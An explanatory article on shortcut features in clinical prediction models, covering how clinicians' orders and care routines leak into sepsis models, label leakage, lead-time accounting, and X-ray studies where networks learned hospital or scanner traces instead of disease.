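# Shortcut features and clinician behavior in clinical prediction models

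## How records of care enter a clinical prediction model

A clinical prediction model is a formula or trained program that estimates the chance that a patient has a condition or will develop it. These models range from short regression equations that use a handful of measurements to neural networks that take in an X-ray, an electrocardiogram or a whole electronic health record. Hospitals use them to identify patients who may deteriorate, die or return soon after discharge, and to warn of sepsis, the organ failure that an infection can cause. Hundreds of American hospitals have used the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the record-software company Epic Systems.

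Most clinical prediction models learn from records that hospitals keep for treatment and billing. These records describe both the patient and what staff did. For example, an unplanned blood test at three in the morning gives information about the patient, but it also shows that a physician was worried enough to order it. Inputs that record staff actions, such as an order, the timing of a test or the choice of scanner, are called care-process features. They often predict outcomes well, but they can also act as shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the outcome in the training data but are not what the model is meant to detect. Shortcuts can fail when care or the setting changes. If part of a model's accuracy comes from staff who already suspected the outcome, it is also unclear how useful that accuracy is.

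### Training and scoring

Developers begin with a table of past patients. Each row describes one patient at one moment, the query time. Most columns hold inputs (age, pulse, laboratory values, orders), and one holds the label, which is 1 if the outcome followed and 0 if it did not. Training adjusts the model's numerical weights to minimize the average penalty across all rows. A common penalty is the logarithmic loss, which is −log(p) if the outcome occurred and −log(1 − p) if it did not, where p is the predicted probability. If the outcome is sepsis, for example, a prediction of 0.9 receives a penalty of about 0.11 when the patient develops it and about 2.30 when the patient does not.

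That formula uses only the prediction and the label, so the penalty is the same whether the 0.9 came from failing kidneys or from a physician's order. Training therefore does not separate signs of illness from signs that someone has noticed the illness, as Yang, Jiao and colleagues point out in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026).

The main score reported for a model is usually the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Only the ranking counts, so dividing every predicted probability by 100 would not change the AUROC, as *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues,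 2024) points out. The paper adds that no AUROC value marks the point at which a model becomes useful.

A hospital that uses a model picks a threshold above which the software raises an alert. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis and that the model raises alerts for 120 patients, including 24 of the 40. Its sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases that it flags, is 24/40, or 60%. Its positive predictive value, the share of alerts for patients who have or develop sepsis, is 24/120, or 20%, so staff answer four false alerts for each true one.

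Models that issue a fresh score every few minutes also need a rule for choosing which of a patient's many scores to evaluate. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset for each patient with sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. The evaluation then depends considerably on the recorded time of onset.

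Developers can test these calculations retrospectively, on stored records, or prospectively, on patients as they arrive. Retrospective testing includes internal validation, which uses patients from the same population that supplied the training data, and external validation, which uses patients from another hospital or period. In a prospective test, the model can use only the data that has reached the hospital's systems by the time it runs. Many hospitals begin prospective testing with silent running, in which the model scores live patients but staff do not see the output. This shows whether inputs arrive on time and how many alerts the threshold would produce. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* explains that testing whether the alerts help anyone requires an interventional study, because the output cannot change what staff do until they see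 it.

### One patient's record

In an invented example, a 71-year-old woman is on a surgical ward two days after a hip operation. On the 06:00 round, a nurse finds that she has a temperature of 38.4 °C, a pulse of 112 and fast breathing. By 07:10 she is confused, and the nurse calls a physician. The physician arrives an hour later, suspects sepsis and orders tests and antibiotics.

This is ordinary good practice. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), which publishes international treatment guidelines, suggests measuring lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when circulation fails. It recommends taking blood cultures, which show whether bacteria are growing in the blood, ideally before the first antibiotic. When sepsis is probable, clinicians should ideally give the antibiotic within an hour of recognizing it. No single test can establish the diagnosis, so it depends on a clinician's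 judgment.

| Entry in the record | Time the entry refers to | When a live model could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal vital signs | 06:00 | 06:25, once the nurse has typed them in |
| Nurse's note: newly confused, doctor called | 07:10 | 07:50, at the end of the shift |
| Lactate test | Ordered 08:15, blood drawn 08:30 | Order at 08:15, value at 08:55 |
| Blood culture | Ordered 08:20, blood drawn 08:35 | Order at 08:20, positive result at 14:00 the next day |
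| Antibiotics | Ordered 08:40, first dose 09:05 | Order at 08:40, dose at 09:05 |
| Fall in blood pressure | 10:00 | 10:10 |
| Physician's diagnosis of sepsis | 11:30 | 11:30 |
| Discharge code for sepsis | The admission as a whole | Five days after she goes home |

The gaps between the second and third columns are realistic. Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025) note in *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* that a positive culture result often reaches the laboratory system more than a day after the blood draw. They also describe a nurse who enters an observation at 10:13 but gives its time as 08:20, an estimate of when the visit took place. Diagnosis codes come even later because coders assign them mainly for billing and finalize them after discharge.

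Clinician recognition is the moment when staff begin to suspect the condition. Here it happened sometime between the nurse's first look at the thermometer and the lactate order, but nobody recorded when. Researchers therefore use a recognition proxy, a recorded event that stands in for it. Yang and colleagues group the candidates into written suspicion, diagnostic orders, treatment and formal documentation. Notes are the most direct evidence of suspicion, but staff write them late and unevenly. Orders have more reliable times, though a lactate test may come from a routine screening protocol rather than from suspicion. Treatment usually begins after the early window has closed, and a diagnosis code can be entered days after recognition.

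The lead time a developer reports, the interval between a model's alert and some later event, depends on the choice of proxy. For example, an alert at 08:30 might come three hours before the written diagnosis but fifteen minutes after the lactate order.

### Five problems in the same record

A developer who extracts this patient's file a year later receives every row of the table at once. This leads to the best-known problem, which is that information from after the query time can end up in the inputs. The sepsis code belongs to the admission as a whole, so a careless join between two database tables will attach it to a prediction supposedly made at 06:30. The culture can cause a subtler error. If its positive result is filed under the time of the blood draw, the model receives it more than 29 hours before the laboratory reported it.

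Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, give the example of a patient who arrives with unexplained abdominal pain and dies days later, after appendicitis, septic shock and cardiac arrest. A model that takes all the final diagnostic codes as inputs would have the codes for septic shock and cardiac arrest even when "predicting" on the first day. The flag that marks a diagnosis as present on admission does not solve this problem, because coders add it after they have assigned the codes.

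Label leakage is the use of information that would not exist or be visible at the query time, when the model makes its prediction. Developers can prevent it by limiting each row to what the system held at that time. Albu and colleagues recommend dating model inputs by when the result entered the system, and outcomes by when the blood was drawn. Checking timestamps catches leakage because every leaked entry reached the system after the query time. However, the check relies on the times in the extract, which sometimes show when an entry was last edited instead of when it was created.

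Some authors define leakage more broadly. *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) defines it as contamination of the inputs with outcome information and argues that avoiding it takes more than a "no time machine" rule. In *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024) count the start of antibiotics as leakage, and even fever or a racing pulse if recorded when sepsis was already obvious at the bedside. The narrower definition is more useful for sorting out causes, because the cases that the broader one adds behave differently and need other remedies.

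The lactate order is in the system at 08:16, so a model that uses it then does not rely on future information, but it has picked up the physician's suspicion. This signal can be strong. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 past patients with similar vital signs, 100 have a fresh lactate order, and sepsis develops in 40 of those 100 and in 18 of the other 900. A model without the order column can only give every patient the average risk of 5.8%, while a model with it can give 40% to patients with an order and 2% to the rest. The order alone, without a lactate value, yields an AUROC of about 0.81, but the physician who placed it learns little from the prediction.

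This is a case of informative observation, in which whether and when somebody measures something carries information about the patient. Yang and colleagues warn that deleting orders does not fully remove this information, because a worried nurse also takes the blood pressure more often. Removing it from free text is even harder. *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026) observes that notes can reflect decisions before anyone formally carries them out. In the example, "doctor called" is visible at 07:50, 25 minutes before the first order. A timestamp check would not catch these traces of suspicion, because they were in the system at the query time. Yang and colleagues ask for a test of the model on the period before a declared recognition proxy, repeated with other plausible proxies. They also explain formally why good prediction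 alone cannot replace this test.

Care also shapes the label. Researchers commonly identify sepsis in stored records by the Sepsis-3 criteria, which combine suspected infection with new organ dysfunction, and they infer suspected infection from what staff did. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) require a culture order, at least two doses of antibiotics, and a rise of two points or more in a standard organ-failure score. They date sepsis to when the patient first meets the criteria. For the woman on the surgical ward, that would be about 10:00, when her confusion and falling blood pressure together bring the rise to two points.

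*Improved Interpretability Without Performance Reduction in a Sepsis Prediction Risk Score* instead dates onset to the first culture or antibiotic order, here 08:20, and identifies organ dysfunction from discharge codes. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, whose data lacked culture results, infers suspected infection from at least three days of antibiotics and dates the suspicion to the start of treatment, here 09:05.

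These differences change what a test measures. If onset is 10:00, the 08:30 alert counts as an early warning, although the model's inputs already included the lactate and culture orders. If onset is 08:20, the same alert is too late to count. If another emergency had kept the physician away for an hour, the order-based onset would have moved to 09:20, and an alert at 07:00 would have gained an hour of lead time even though the model and the illness were the same. A patient with sepsis whom nobody cultures or treats appears in the table as a negative. A timestamp check cannot detect any of these problems because it tests when the inputs became available, not what the label means. Developers have to state what the endpoint means clinically and how staff actions confirm and date it.

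Treatment also affects the risk a model learns to predict. Suppose the model's target is death within 30 days. A woman with fever and confusion recovers on antibiotics and goes home, so her label is correctly 0. Trained on enough patients like her, the model will assign a modest risk to fever with confusion, because the ward treats that combination quickly. It estimates the risk of death under the care this hospital usually gives. A physician deciding whether to treat needs a counterfactual prediction, which is an estimate of the patient's risk under a stated treatment, such as no treatment, regardless of the care actually given. Lasko and colleagues describe the same confusion between survival with usual hospital care and survival after being sent home without it. Checking timestamps won't reveal this problem, since it can occur even when every input is on time and every label is correct.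 Comparing treatments requires causal methods or a trial.

Yang and colleagues classify only these four problems and focus mainly on tables of clinical data. Images add a fifth. Suppose the physician also orders a chest X-ray, and a radiographer takes it at the bedside with a portable machine because the patient is too ill to move. Portable machines leave traces in the image, such as the angle of the view or a printed marker, and a model can learn that images with those traces tend to come from sicker people. When developers pool images from several hospitals, such traces can also reveal which hospital an image came from. If one hospital treats far more pneumonia than another, a model can predict pneumonia fairly well by recognizing the hospital. Lasko and colleagues note that the pixels alone can be enough to identify the hospital. Checking timestamps does not reveal the problem because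 the traces are in the image from the moment of exposure.

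## What probability theory says about learning from clinicians' actions

Training favors any input that lowers the average penalty, including a physician's order. Experiments suggest that neural networks can even rely on a simple signal instead of a more accurate one. Probability theory applies to every kind of model and can show how much an order improves prediction and whether that improvement gives staff any new information.

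### Why networks often settle for simple signals

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the layout changed, because it had learned position instead of shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller. Position, shape and pixel count all give the right answer on pictures that follow the training layout, so testing on such pictures cannot show which rule the network learned. Internal validation of a clinical model has the same weakness, because if orders track sepsis in the training data, they also track it in the held-out data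 from the same hospital.

The rule a network learns depends on its architecture, its data, the penalty and the procedure that adjusts its weights. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues studied the preference for simple rules in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020). They measured an input's simplicity by how few straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the two classes using that input alone. They proved that when a simple input and a more complex one each predict the label perfectly, standard training of a network with one hidden layer puts nearly all the weight on the simple one.

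In one of their experiments, each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, always pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks classified the pairs perfectly from the digit alone. Shuffling the photographs did not change their accuracy, although a network trained only on the photographs reached 95.4%. In another data set, the simple input predicted the label correctly 95% of the time and each of the complex inputs did so 100% of the time. The networks still relied on the simple input and reached about 95% accuracy, compared with 100% when that input was removed.

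A lactate order is a single yes-or-no column, whereas early sepsis may show only in a combination of pulse, age and several blood values. The parallel with Shah and colleagues' experiments is plausible, but they built this contrast into their data and offer its wider relevance as a conjecture. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) adds support from another artificial task. A network trained in the standard way relied on a shortcut even though a stable input predicted the label perfectly, and it then memorized the training cases in which the shortcut failed.

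More recent work suggests that the preference is less absolute. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reexamined the digits and photographs and found that the top-ranked components of trained networks generally do pick up the photograph. The preference also depends on the training procedure. According to *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), ordinary gradient descent in simple linear networks learns patterns one after another, starting with the strongest. Spectral gradient descent, which the paper analyzes to understand a newer optimizer, Muon, learns them all at once and so loses this form of the bias.

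The amount of data also affects which signal a model learns. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat training as a search for the shortest total description, meaning the bits needed to state a rule plus the bits needed to correct its errors on every example. A simple rule gives the shortest total when there are few examples, but with more examples a complicated rule can give a shorter one because it needs fewer corrections. They tested this on handwritten digits with added colors and watermarks, and the predicted switching points correlated with the observed ones at 0.976. As the amount of data grew, the networks switched from using color to using the digit's shape, and then to using the watermarks, which were specific to the source of each image. If this carries over to hospitals, a larger set of records will not necessarily stop a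 model from relying on care-process features, since the ordering habits of particular wards are also complicated cues that work only locally.

### How a suspicion becomes an input

The mathematical appendix by Yang and colleagues does not depend on these findings about networks. It starts from four quantities. W is the outcome, such as sepsis. B is the clinician's existing judgment, here either concern or no concern. A is a recorded action, such as a lactate order. V is all the model's other inputs.

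Proposition S1 rests on one assumption, the transmission condition: for patients with the same B and V, the action carries no further information about the outcome. An order may reflect concern, routine or chance, but nothing else about the patient. Under that condition, the appendix derives the following equation (numbered S4) for patients who share the same V:

P(order | case) − P(order | non-case) = [P(order | concern) − P(order | no concern)] × [P(concern | case) − P(concern | non-case)]

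Suppose that staff worry about 80% of patients who will develop sepsis and 10% of the others, and that they order lactate for 90% of the patients who worry them and 10% of the rest. Patients who will develop sepsis then have a lactate order 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time, and the others 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. The gap of 56 percentage points is the difference in ordering rates between patients who do and don't worry staff (0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8) times the difference in rates of concern between patients who will and won't develop sepsis (0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7).

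Because the factors multiply, the signal disappears if either is zero. If a ward tests everyone on admission, the presence of a test carries no information about suspicion, however perceptive the physicians are. The link between suspicion and testing can also differ between tests in the same place. *Evaluation of Sepsis Algorithmic Alerts Among Hospitalized Pediatric Patients in Qatar* reports that staff measured lactate in 77.1% of children whom clinicians suspected of sepsis without an alert, and in 19.7% of children whom an automated alert had flagged. For blood cultures the shares were 91.4% and 80.3%. If these rates replaced the invented 90% and 10%, the gap in testing between cases and non-cases would be about 40 percentage points for lactate and 8 for cultures. This calculation is rough because clinicians may have suspected sepsis in some of the flagged children too.

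The judgment must also contain information that V lacks. If a physician worried exactly when the pulse passed 110, a model that already had the pulse would gain nothing from the order. Clinicians do seem to have such additional information. *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, a systematic review, found that nurses often describe worry before vital signs change, though its evidence was retrospective.

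*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduced a formal test of this point and applied it to 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. The test paired patients who were identical on the nine inputs to a standard risk score, then swapped the physicians' admission decisions within each pair. If the decisions carried no useful information beyond those inputs, swapping should help about as often as it hurts. Among 1,000 identical pairs, swapping made the decisions worse in 42 and better in 2. Yet the physicians were right only 55% of the time, compared with 60% for a rule that admitted everyone with a score above 1. A clinician's action can therefore improve a model even when the clinician is less accurate than a simple formula. However, the test used only nine inputs, so a fuller record might already contain some of what the physicians knew.

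### What the order adds, and for whom

The invented rates give the following counts for 1,000 patients with the same V, of whom 100 develop sepsis:

| | Lactate ordered | No order |
|---|---|---|
| Staff concerned | 72 of 153 develop sepsis (47%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |
| Staff not concerned | 2 of 83 (2.4%) | 18 of 747 (2.4%) |
| All patients | 74 of 236 (31%) | 26 of 764 (3.4%) |

A model that sees V but no orders can do no better than predict a 10% risk of sepsis for everyone, for an average logarithmic penalty of 0.325. Adding the order column improves the prediction, because the model can then predict 31% or 3.4% depending on the order, and the penalty falls to 0.260. By Proposition S2, the drop in penalty, here 0.065, always equals the conditional mutual information between order and outcome, which is the amount by which the order reduces uncertainty about the outcome once V is known.

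It follows that any model with an average penalty below 0.325 in this population must use the orders, because no model can get below that figure without them. This holds for both regressions and neural networks. The result is hard to apply in a real hospital, where nobody knows the lowest average penalty a model could achieve without the orders.

Proposition S3 instead considers someone who already knows V and whether staff are concerned. That person learns nothing more about the risk from the order, or from any score computed from V and the order, because the risk within each of the table's first two rows is the same with and without an order. The order also reflects the concern only imperfectly. If the model had the concern itself as an input, the penalty would fall by 0.113, so the order carries about 57% of that information.

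The proposition gives a reason not to treat the improvement from orders as evidence that the model detected the illness before the staff did. It does not imply that the model is useless, because it compares the model with a person who has the clinician's judgment and also makes full use of V. A tired physician who has overlooked a falling platelet count is not making full use of V, and a model that combines platelets with orders could still help. Yang and colleagues also accept that organizing or passing on existing judgment can be valuable. For example, a night physician who does not know what worried the day team might learn it from the score.

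### Splitting the lead time

Lead time to diagnosis can create the same false impression. Proposition S5 splits it at the recognition proxy:

(diagnosis − alert) = (recognition proxy − alert) + (diagnosis − recognition proxy)

Suppose that a physician orders lactate at 08:00, the model raises an alert at 10:00 and the physician records sepsis at 20:00. The alert's lead time is ten hours, which is the 12 hours from the order to the diagnosis minus the two hours from the order to the alert. If the physician had recorded the diagnosis at midnight instead, the reported lead time would have grown to 14 hours, but the alert would still have come two hours after the order.

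Yang and colleagues construct a case in which half the patients develop a disease, and a physician becomes concerned about exactly those patients and places an order for each one. A model that copies the order has an AUROC of 1, but every alert comes after the physician has acted. The time between alert and disease can be arbitrarily long, and the model uses no information from the future. Real clinicians are not this accurate, but the example shows that a high AUROC and a long lead time cannot together establish early recognition.

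The identity holds for each patient who has all three times, so it also holds for averages over those patients. It may not hold for medians, because the median of a sum can differ from the sum of the medians. Patients without an alert, a proxy or an event don't have all the intervals, and Yang and colleagues ask developers to report them separately.

An alert that precedes the proxy may still be a forecast rather than recognition of a change that has already begun. Proposition S8 in the appendix separates the two using reviewers who judge the record at each moment from only the information available by then. If they find no recognizable change at 04:00 but find one at 06:00, an alert at 07:00 followed by an order at 08:00 counts as recognition before the order. An alert at 03:00 was a forecast, and one at 05:00 could be either. These classifications depend on the reviewers being right that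 the change became recognizable between 04:00 and 06:00.

A model trained on future events cannot replace the reviewers, because it estimates the chance of a later event rather than the chance that a patient has already begun to deteriorate recognizably. Suppose it correctly gives one group of patients a 30% chance of a later sepsis diagnosis and another group 70%. In Yang and colleagues' example, if deterioration always leads to the diagnosis and nothing else does, the chances that patients in these groups have already begun to deteriorate recognizably are also 30% and 70%. If the diagnosis instead follows in 80% of deteriorating patients and 20% of the others, those chances are 17% and 83%. The recorded events are equally consistent with both sets of assumptions.

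### Do actions carry only judgment?

The results on orders and judgment depend heavily on the transmission condition, which can fail in hospitals in several ways. One is that orders may follow rules. *Evaluation of antibiotic escalation in response to nurse-driven inpatient sepsis screen* describes a hospital's screening procedure in which nurses draw lactate and blood cultures when they suspect infection and the patient also has at least two signs of inflammation and evidence of organ dysfunction. This rule doesn't break the condition if the model already receives those signs, but otherwise the order reflects facts about the patient that are in neither V nor the nurse's suspicion.

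A simple split into concern and no concern also leaves out how worried staff are. In *The fifth vital sign?*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) asked nurses to rate their worry from 0 to 4 over 31,159 patient-shifts, where 2 or more meant that they thought the patient was deteriorating. A physician or other provider came to the bedside in 29% of cases after nurses raised a rating to 2 during a shift, and in 43% after they raised it to 4. The chance of an emergency team call within 24 hours was 16% after a rating of 2 or more and 63% after a rating of 4. So a bedside visit probably carries information about the patient's risk even among patients who all count as "concerning". Defining B as the full five-point rating would remove this particular problem, but the outcome would still not be independent of the nurses, because their worry is a common reason for calling the team.

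It also matters whose judgment B represents. In *Ground truth labels challenge the validity of sepsis consensus definitions* (Lindner, Schamoni and colleagues, 2022), senior physicians at a German surgical intensive care unit recorded their opinion of every patient each day. Pairs of physicians agreed almost perfectly on whether sepsis was present but only slightly on whether they suspected infection. If B is one physician's view, an order from a colleague who suspects something else can add information. Letting B stand for the whole team's judgment makes the condition more believable but harder to check.

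Actions can also change the outcome. In the invented example, suppose that a lactate order leads to earlier antibiotics and so prevents a third of the cases among patients who concern the clinician and have an order. Their risk falls from 47% to 31%, while the risk for concerning patients without an order stays at 47%. Among concerning patients, those without an order are now at higher risk, and the clinician's concern alone does not reveal this difference. Alur and colleagues list this problem as a limitation of their test.

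Ordinary records are not enough to determine whether the condition holds. Yang and colleagues describe two hospitals whose data would look identical. In one, clinicians recognize every case and order a test for it. In the other, clinicians' opinions are uninformative, and a routine process that responds directly to the patient's state orders the same tests. A model would use the orders the same way at both hospitals, but it would be learning from clinicians' judgment only at the first. Telling the hospitals apart requires extra evidence, such as the reason for each order or timed ratings of concern like those Romero-Brufau and colleagues collected.

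### From possible models to a particular one

The appendix also shows how relying on actions could make a model less accurate at another hospital. In its example, half of all patients have the condition, and an action matches the patient's true status 90% of the time in one group of clinicians and 60% in another. A model trained on equal numbers from both groups predicts a 75% chance of the condition whenever the action is present, which is too low for the first group and too high for the second. In the second group, its average squared error is 0.2625, slightly worse than the 0.25 from predicting 50% for everyone. The action is equally common in both groups, so a hospital that monitored only how often clinicians took it would miss the problem.

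Clinicians do differ in reliability. Romero-Brufau and colleagues found that reviewers confirmed 68% of the possible deteriorations reported by nurses with less than a year's experience, and 79% of those reported by more experienced nurses. But the example proves only that performance can fall in this way. The same model would do better at a hospital with more reliable clinicians. The proofs also assume that ordering habits stay fixed, although staff may change them once they start seeing a model's alerts.

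The proofs also cannot establish how much a given model relies on orders, or whether its alerts come late. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) shows why overall accuracy cannot establish this either. The paper describes 15 versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury, trained on records from 703,782 patients and differing only in the random starting point and the type of network unit. The versions scored almost the same, between 34.59 and 36.61 on a precision-based measure. Tests that altered the timing and number of laboratory results still left it unclear how much such a model depends on the routines of care, because neither the data nor the accuracy determined the answer.

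## Imaging models tested at other hospitals and on matched patients

Overall accuracy does not show how much a model depends on the routines of care, so researchers have tested models on different patients. Some test a finished model at another hospital, where the routines differ. Others choose test patients so that those with and without the disease received similar care. The best-known results are for X-rays and date from 2018 to 2021. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have applied similar tests to newer networks.

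### How care leaves traces in an X-ray

The portable machines that staff use for the sickest patients also change the view. At the bedside, the beam usually passes through the chest from front to back, but it passes from back to front when a patient can stand in the radiology department. The make of the machine often depends on the department, and a radiographer adds a metal left or right marker in the local style.

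At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, about 80% of chest X-rays came from portable machines. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network to tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, and it made no errors on 6,254 test images. They noticed only afterwards, when they looked through the images, that the departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed.

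Pneumonia was more common in the ward images (41.1%) than in the emergency department images (32.8%), so a network could use the department as a shortcut. But the shortcut would be weak. Only 7% of these images came from the emergency department, and the paper's counts imply that ranking patients by department alone would give an AUROC of about 0.51. A network may identify the source of every image and still gain almost nothing, because the gain depends on how much disease rates differ between the sources and how many patients come from each.

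### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

The differences between hospitals were much larger. Zech and colleagues collected 112,120 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labeled as pneumonia was 1.2% at the NIH, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.0% in Indiana. The team trained the same type of network on images from the NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and kept a fifth of the patients at each of these two hospitals for testing. They used the Indiana images only as an external test of the pneumonia models. The table gives the AUROCs.

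| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both tests pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The NIH model's performance fell by 0.055 at Mount Sinai, and the Mount Sinai model's fell by 0.085 at the NIH. Neither model did significantly worse in Indiana than at the hospital where it was trained, but Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a real drop.

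The model trained on both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on the pooled test images, yet within each hospital it did about as well as the model trained there alone. Its high pooled score comes from comparisons between images from different hospitals. About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from the NIH. If every Mount Sinai image is ranked above every NIH image, 73% of the pairs of one image with pneumonia and one without are ranked correctly, and another 25% are tied. Ties count as half, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues obtained 0.861 with such a rule, which uses only the hospital each image came from.

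A network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai test images. The metal markers helped but were not necessary. In a sample of 100 NIH images, each divided into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. Removing the markers would therefore leave many other clues to the hospital, perhaps from image processing or file compression.

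In Indiana, the AUROC of the model trained on both hospitals fell to 0.815. That was still higher than the AUROCs of the two single-hospital models there, although the difference could be due to chance. So there is no sign that pooling made the model worse for new hospitals, but the pooled score greatly overstated how well the model could detect pneumonia.

To test whether differences in disease rates caused this, Zech and colleagues built five data sets, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% in every set but varied how the cases were split between the hospitals.

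| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUROC, pooled test | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The network did about as well in Indiana as on the pooled test when the rates were equal. As the rates moved apart, the pooled score rose and the Indiana score fell. This is better evidence of a shortcut than the natural comparison, because the hospitals, labeling methods and number of cases stayed the same. The rise on the pooled test is clear, but the fall in Indiana is less certain because the confidence intervals for the balanced set and the most extreme sets overlap.

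### COVID-19 detectors

In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers took all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another. Any consistent difference between the sources then predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) examined what networks learn from such data in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* the following year.

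Researchers rebuilt a typical training set from 408 COVID-19 X-rays of 262 patients, collected from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 NIH images, all counted as negative. For the external test, they used 1,596 images of 1,015 patients with COVID-19 from several hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain, and 96,270 negative images from a single hospital there. The networks did well on new images from their original sources but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish ones.

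Networks trained on the Spanish data and tested on the first set also did much worse. DeGrave and colleagues had expected less trouble because the Spanish positive and negative images came from one region, but the two groups of images still came from separate collections made in different periods.

DeGrave and colleagues tested whether the drop occurred because disease was harder to see in the Spanish images. Images in scientific publications tend to show obvious disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. The drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. Simpler models did not reduce it either.

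The researchers then looked for the features the networks used. Saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a prediction, sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also side markers, image corners and the diaphragm. Another network, trained to make negative images look positive and positive images look negative, changed the lungs as well as the markers and borders. The data therefore contained real signs of disease alongside the shortcuts. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image changed the predictions far more than swapping random patches did.

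There is little evidence that these detectors harmed patients. In a news report by the University of Washington's Allen School of computer science (2021), DeGrave said clinical use was probably "rare or nonexistent" because physicians usually relied on laboratory tests. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek advised every participating hospital to contribute both positive and negative cases.

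Better data collection seems to help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) tested four COVID-19 collections for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images. It found both in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, and neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. The tests covered only those two differences, so the three collections may contain other shortcuts.

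### When both hospitals have the same habit

External validation can expose a shortcut only if the shortcut works differently at the new hospital. Suppose that two hospitals each X-ray the chests of 1,000 patients, using portable machines for 200 of them. At both hospitals, 40% of the portable group and 10% of the others have pneumonia. A model that detects only whether a portable machine was used has an AUROC of 0.68 at both hospitals, but 0.5 among patients X-rayed with portable machines. Like a score based on a lactate order, the model gives the physician who ordered the X-ray no new information.

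Zech and colleagues warned that such models may transfer well and still be of little clinical use, citing portable machines and the chest drains used to treat a collapsed lung as examples. DeGrave and colleagues found signs of the same problem in their data. Networks trained to recognize the direction of the beam or the patient's sex still worked on external images, and positive and negative patients were positioned differently in similar ways in both data sets. Some of the performance that remained in the external test may therefore also have come from shortcuts. The researchers inferred that only a minority of the original performance reflected signs of COVID-19, but they did not measure how much of the remaining performance depended on sex, view or position.

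A fall in performance is also ambiguous. All of Indiana's X-rays came from outpatients, while most of Mount Sinai's came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. At Mount Sinai, an X-ray was labeled as showing pneumonia even when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility. Differences like these could change the AUROC even of a model that used only the lungs. External validation is still the right way to find out whether a model works at a particular hospital, but explaining the result requires a test that separates the effects of illness from the effects of care.

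### Hip fractures and matched patients

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, tried this within one hospital system. They collected 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 Mount Sinai patients, and 3% of the X-rays showed a fracture. They also recorded five facts about the patient (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall) and 14 about hospital processes, such as the scanner, the department and whether the order was marked as a priority.

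Models could predict all 20 variables from the image alone to some degree. Their AUROC was 1.00 for identifying which of the two most common scanners took the image, 0.79 for identifying priority orders, and 0.78 for detecting fractures. A model given only the process variables known when the X-ray was taken predicted fractures with an AUROC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve it.

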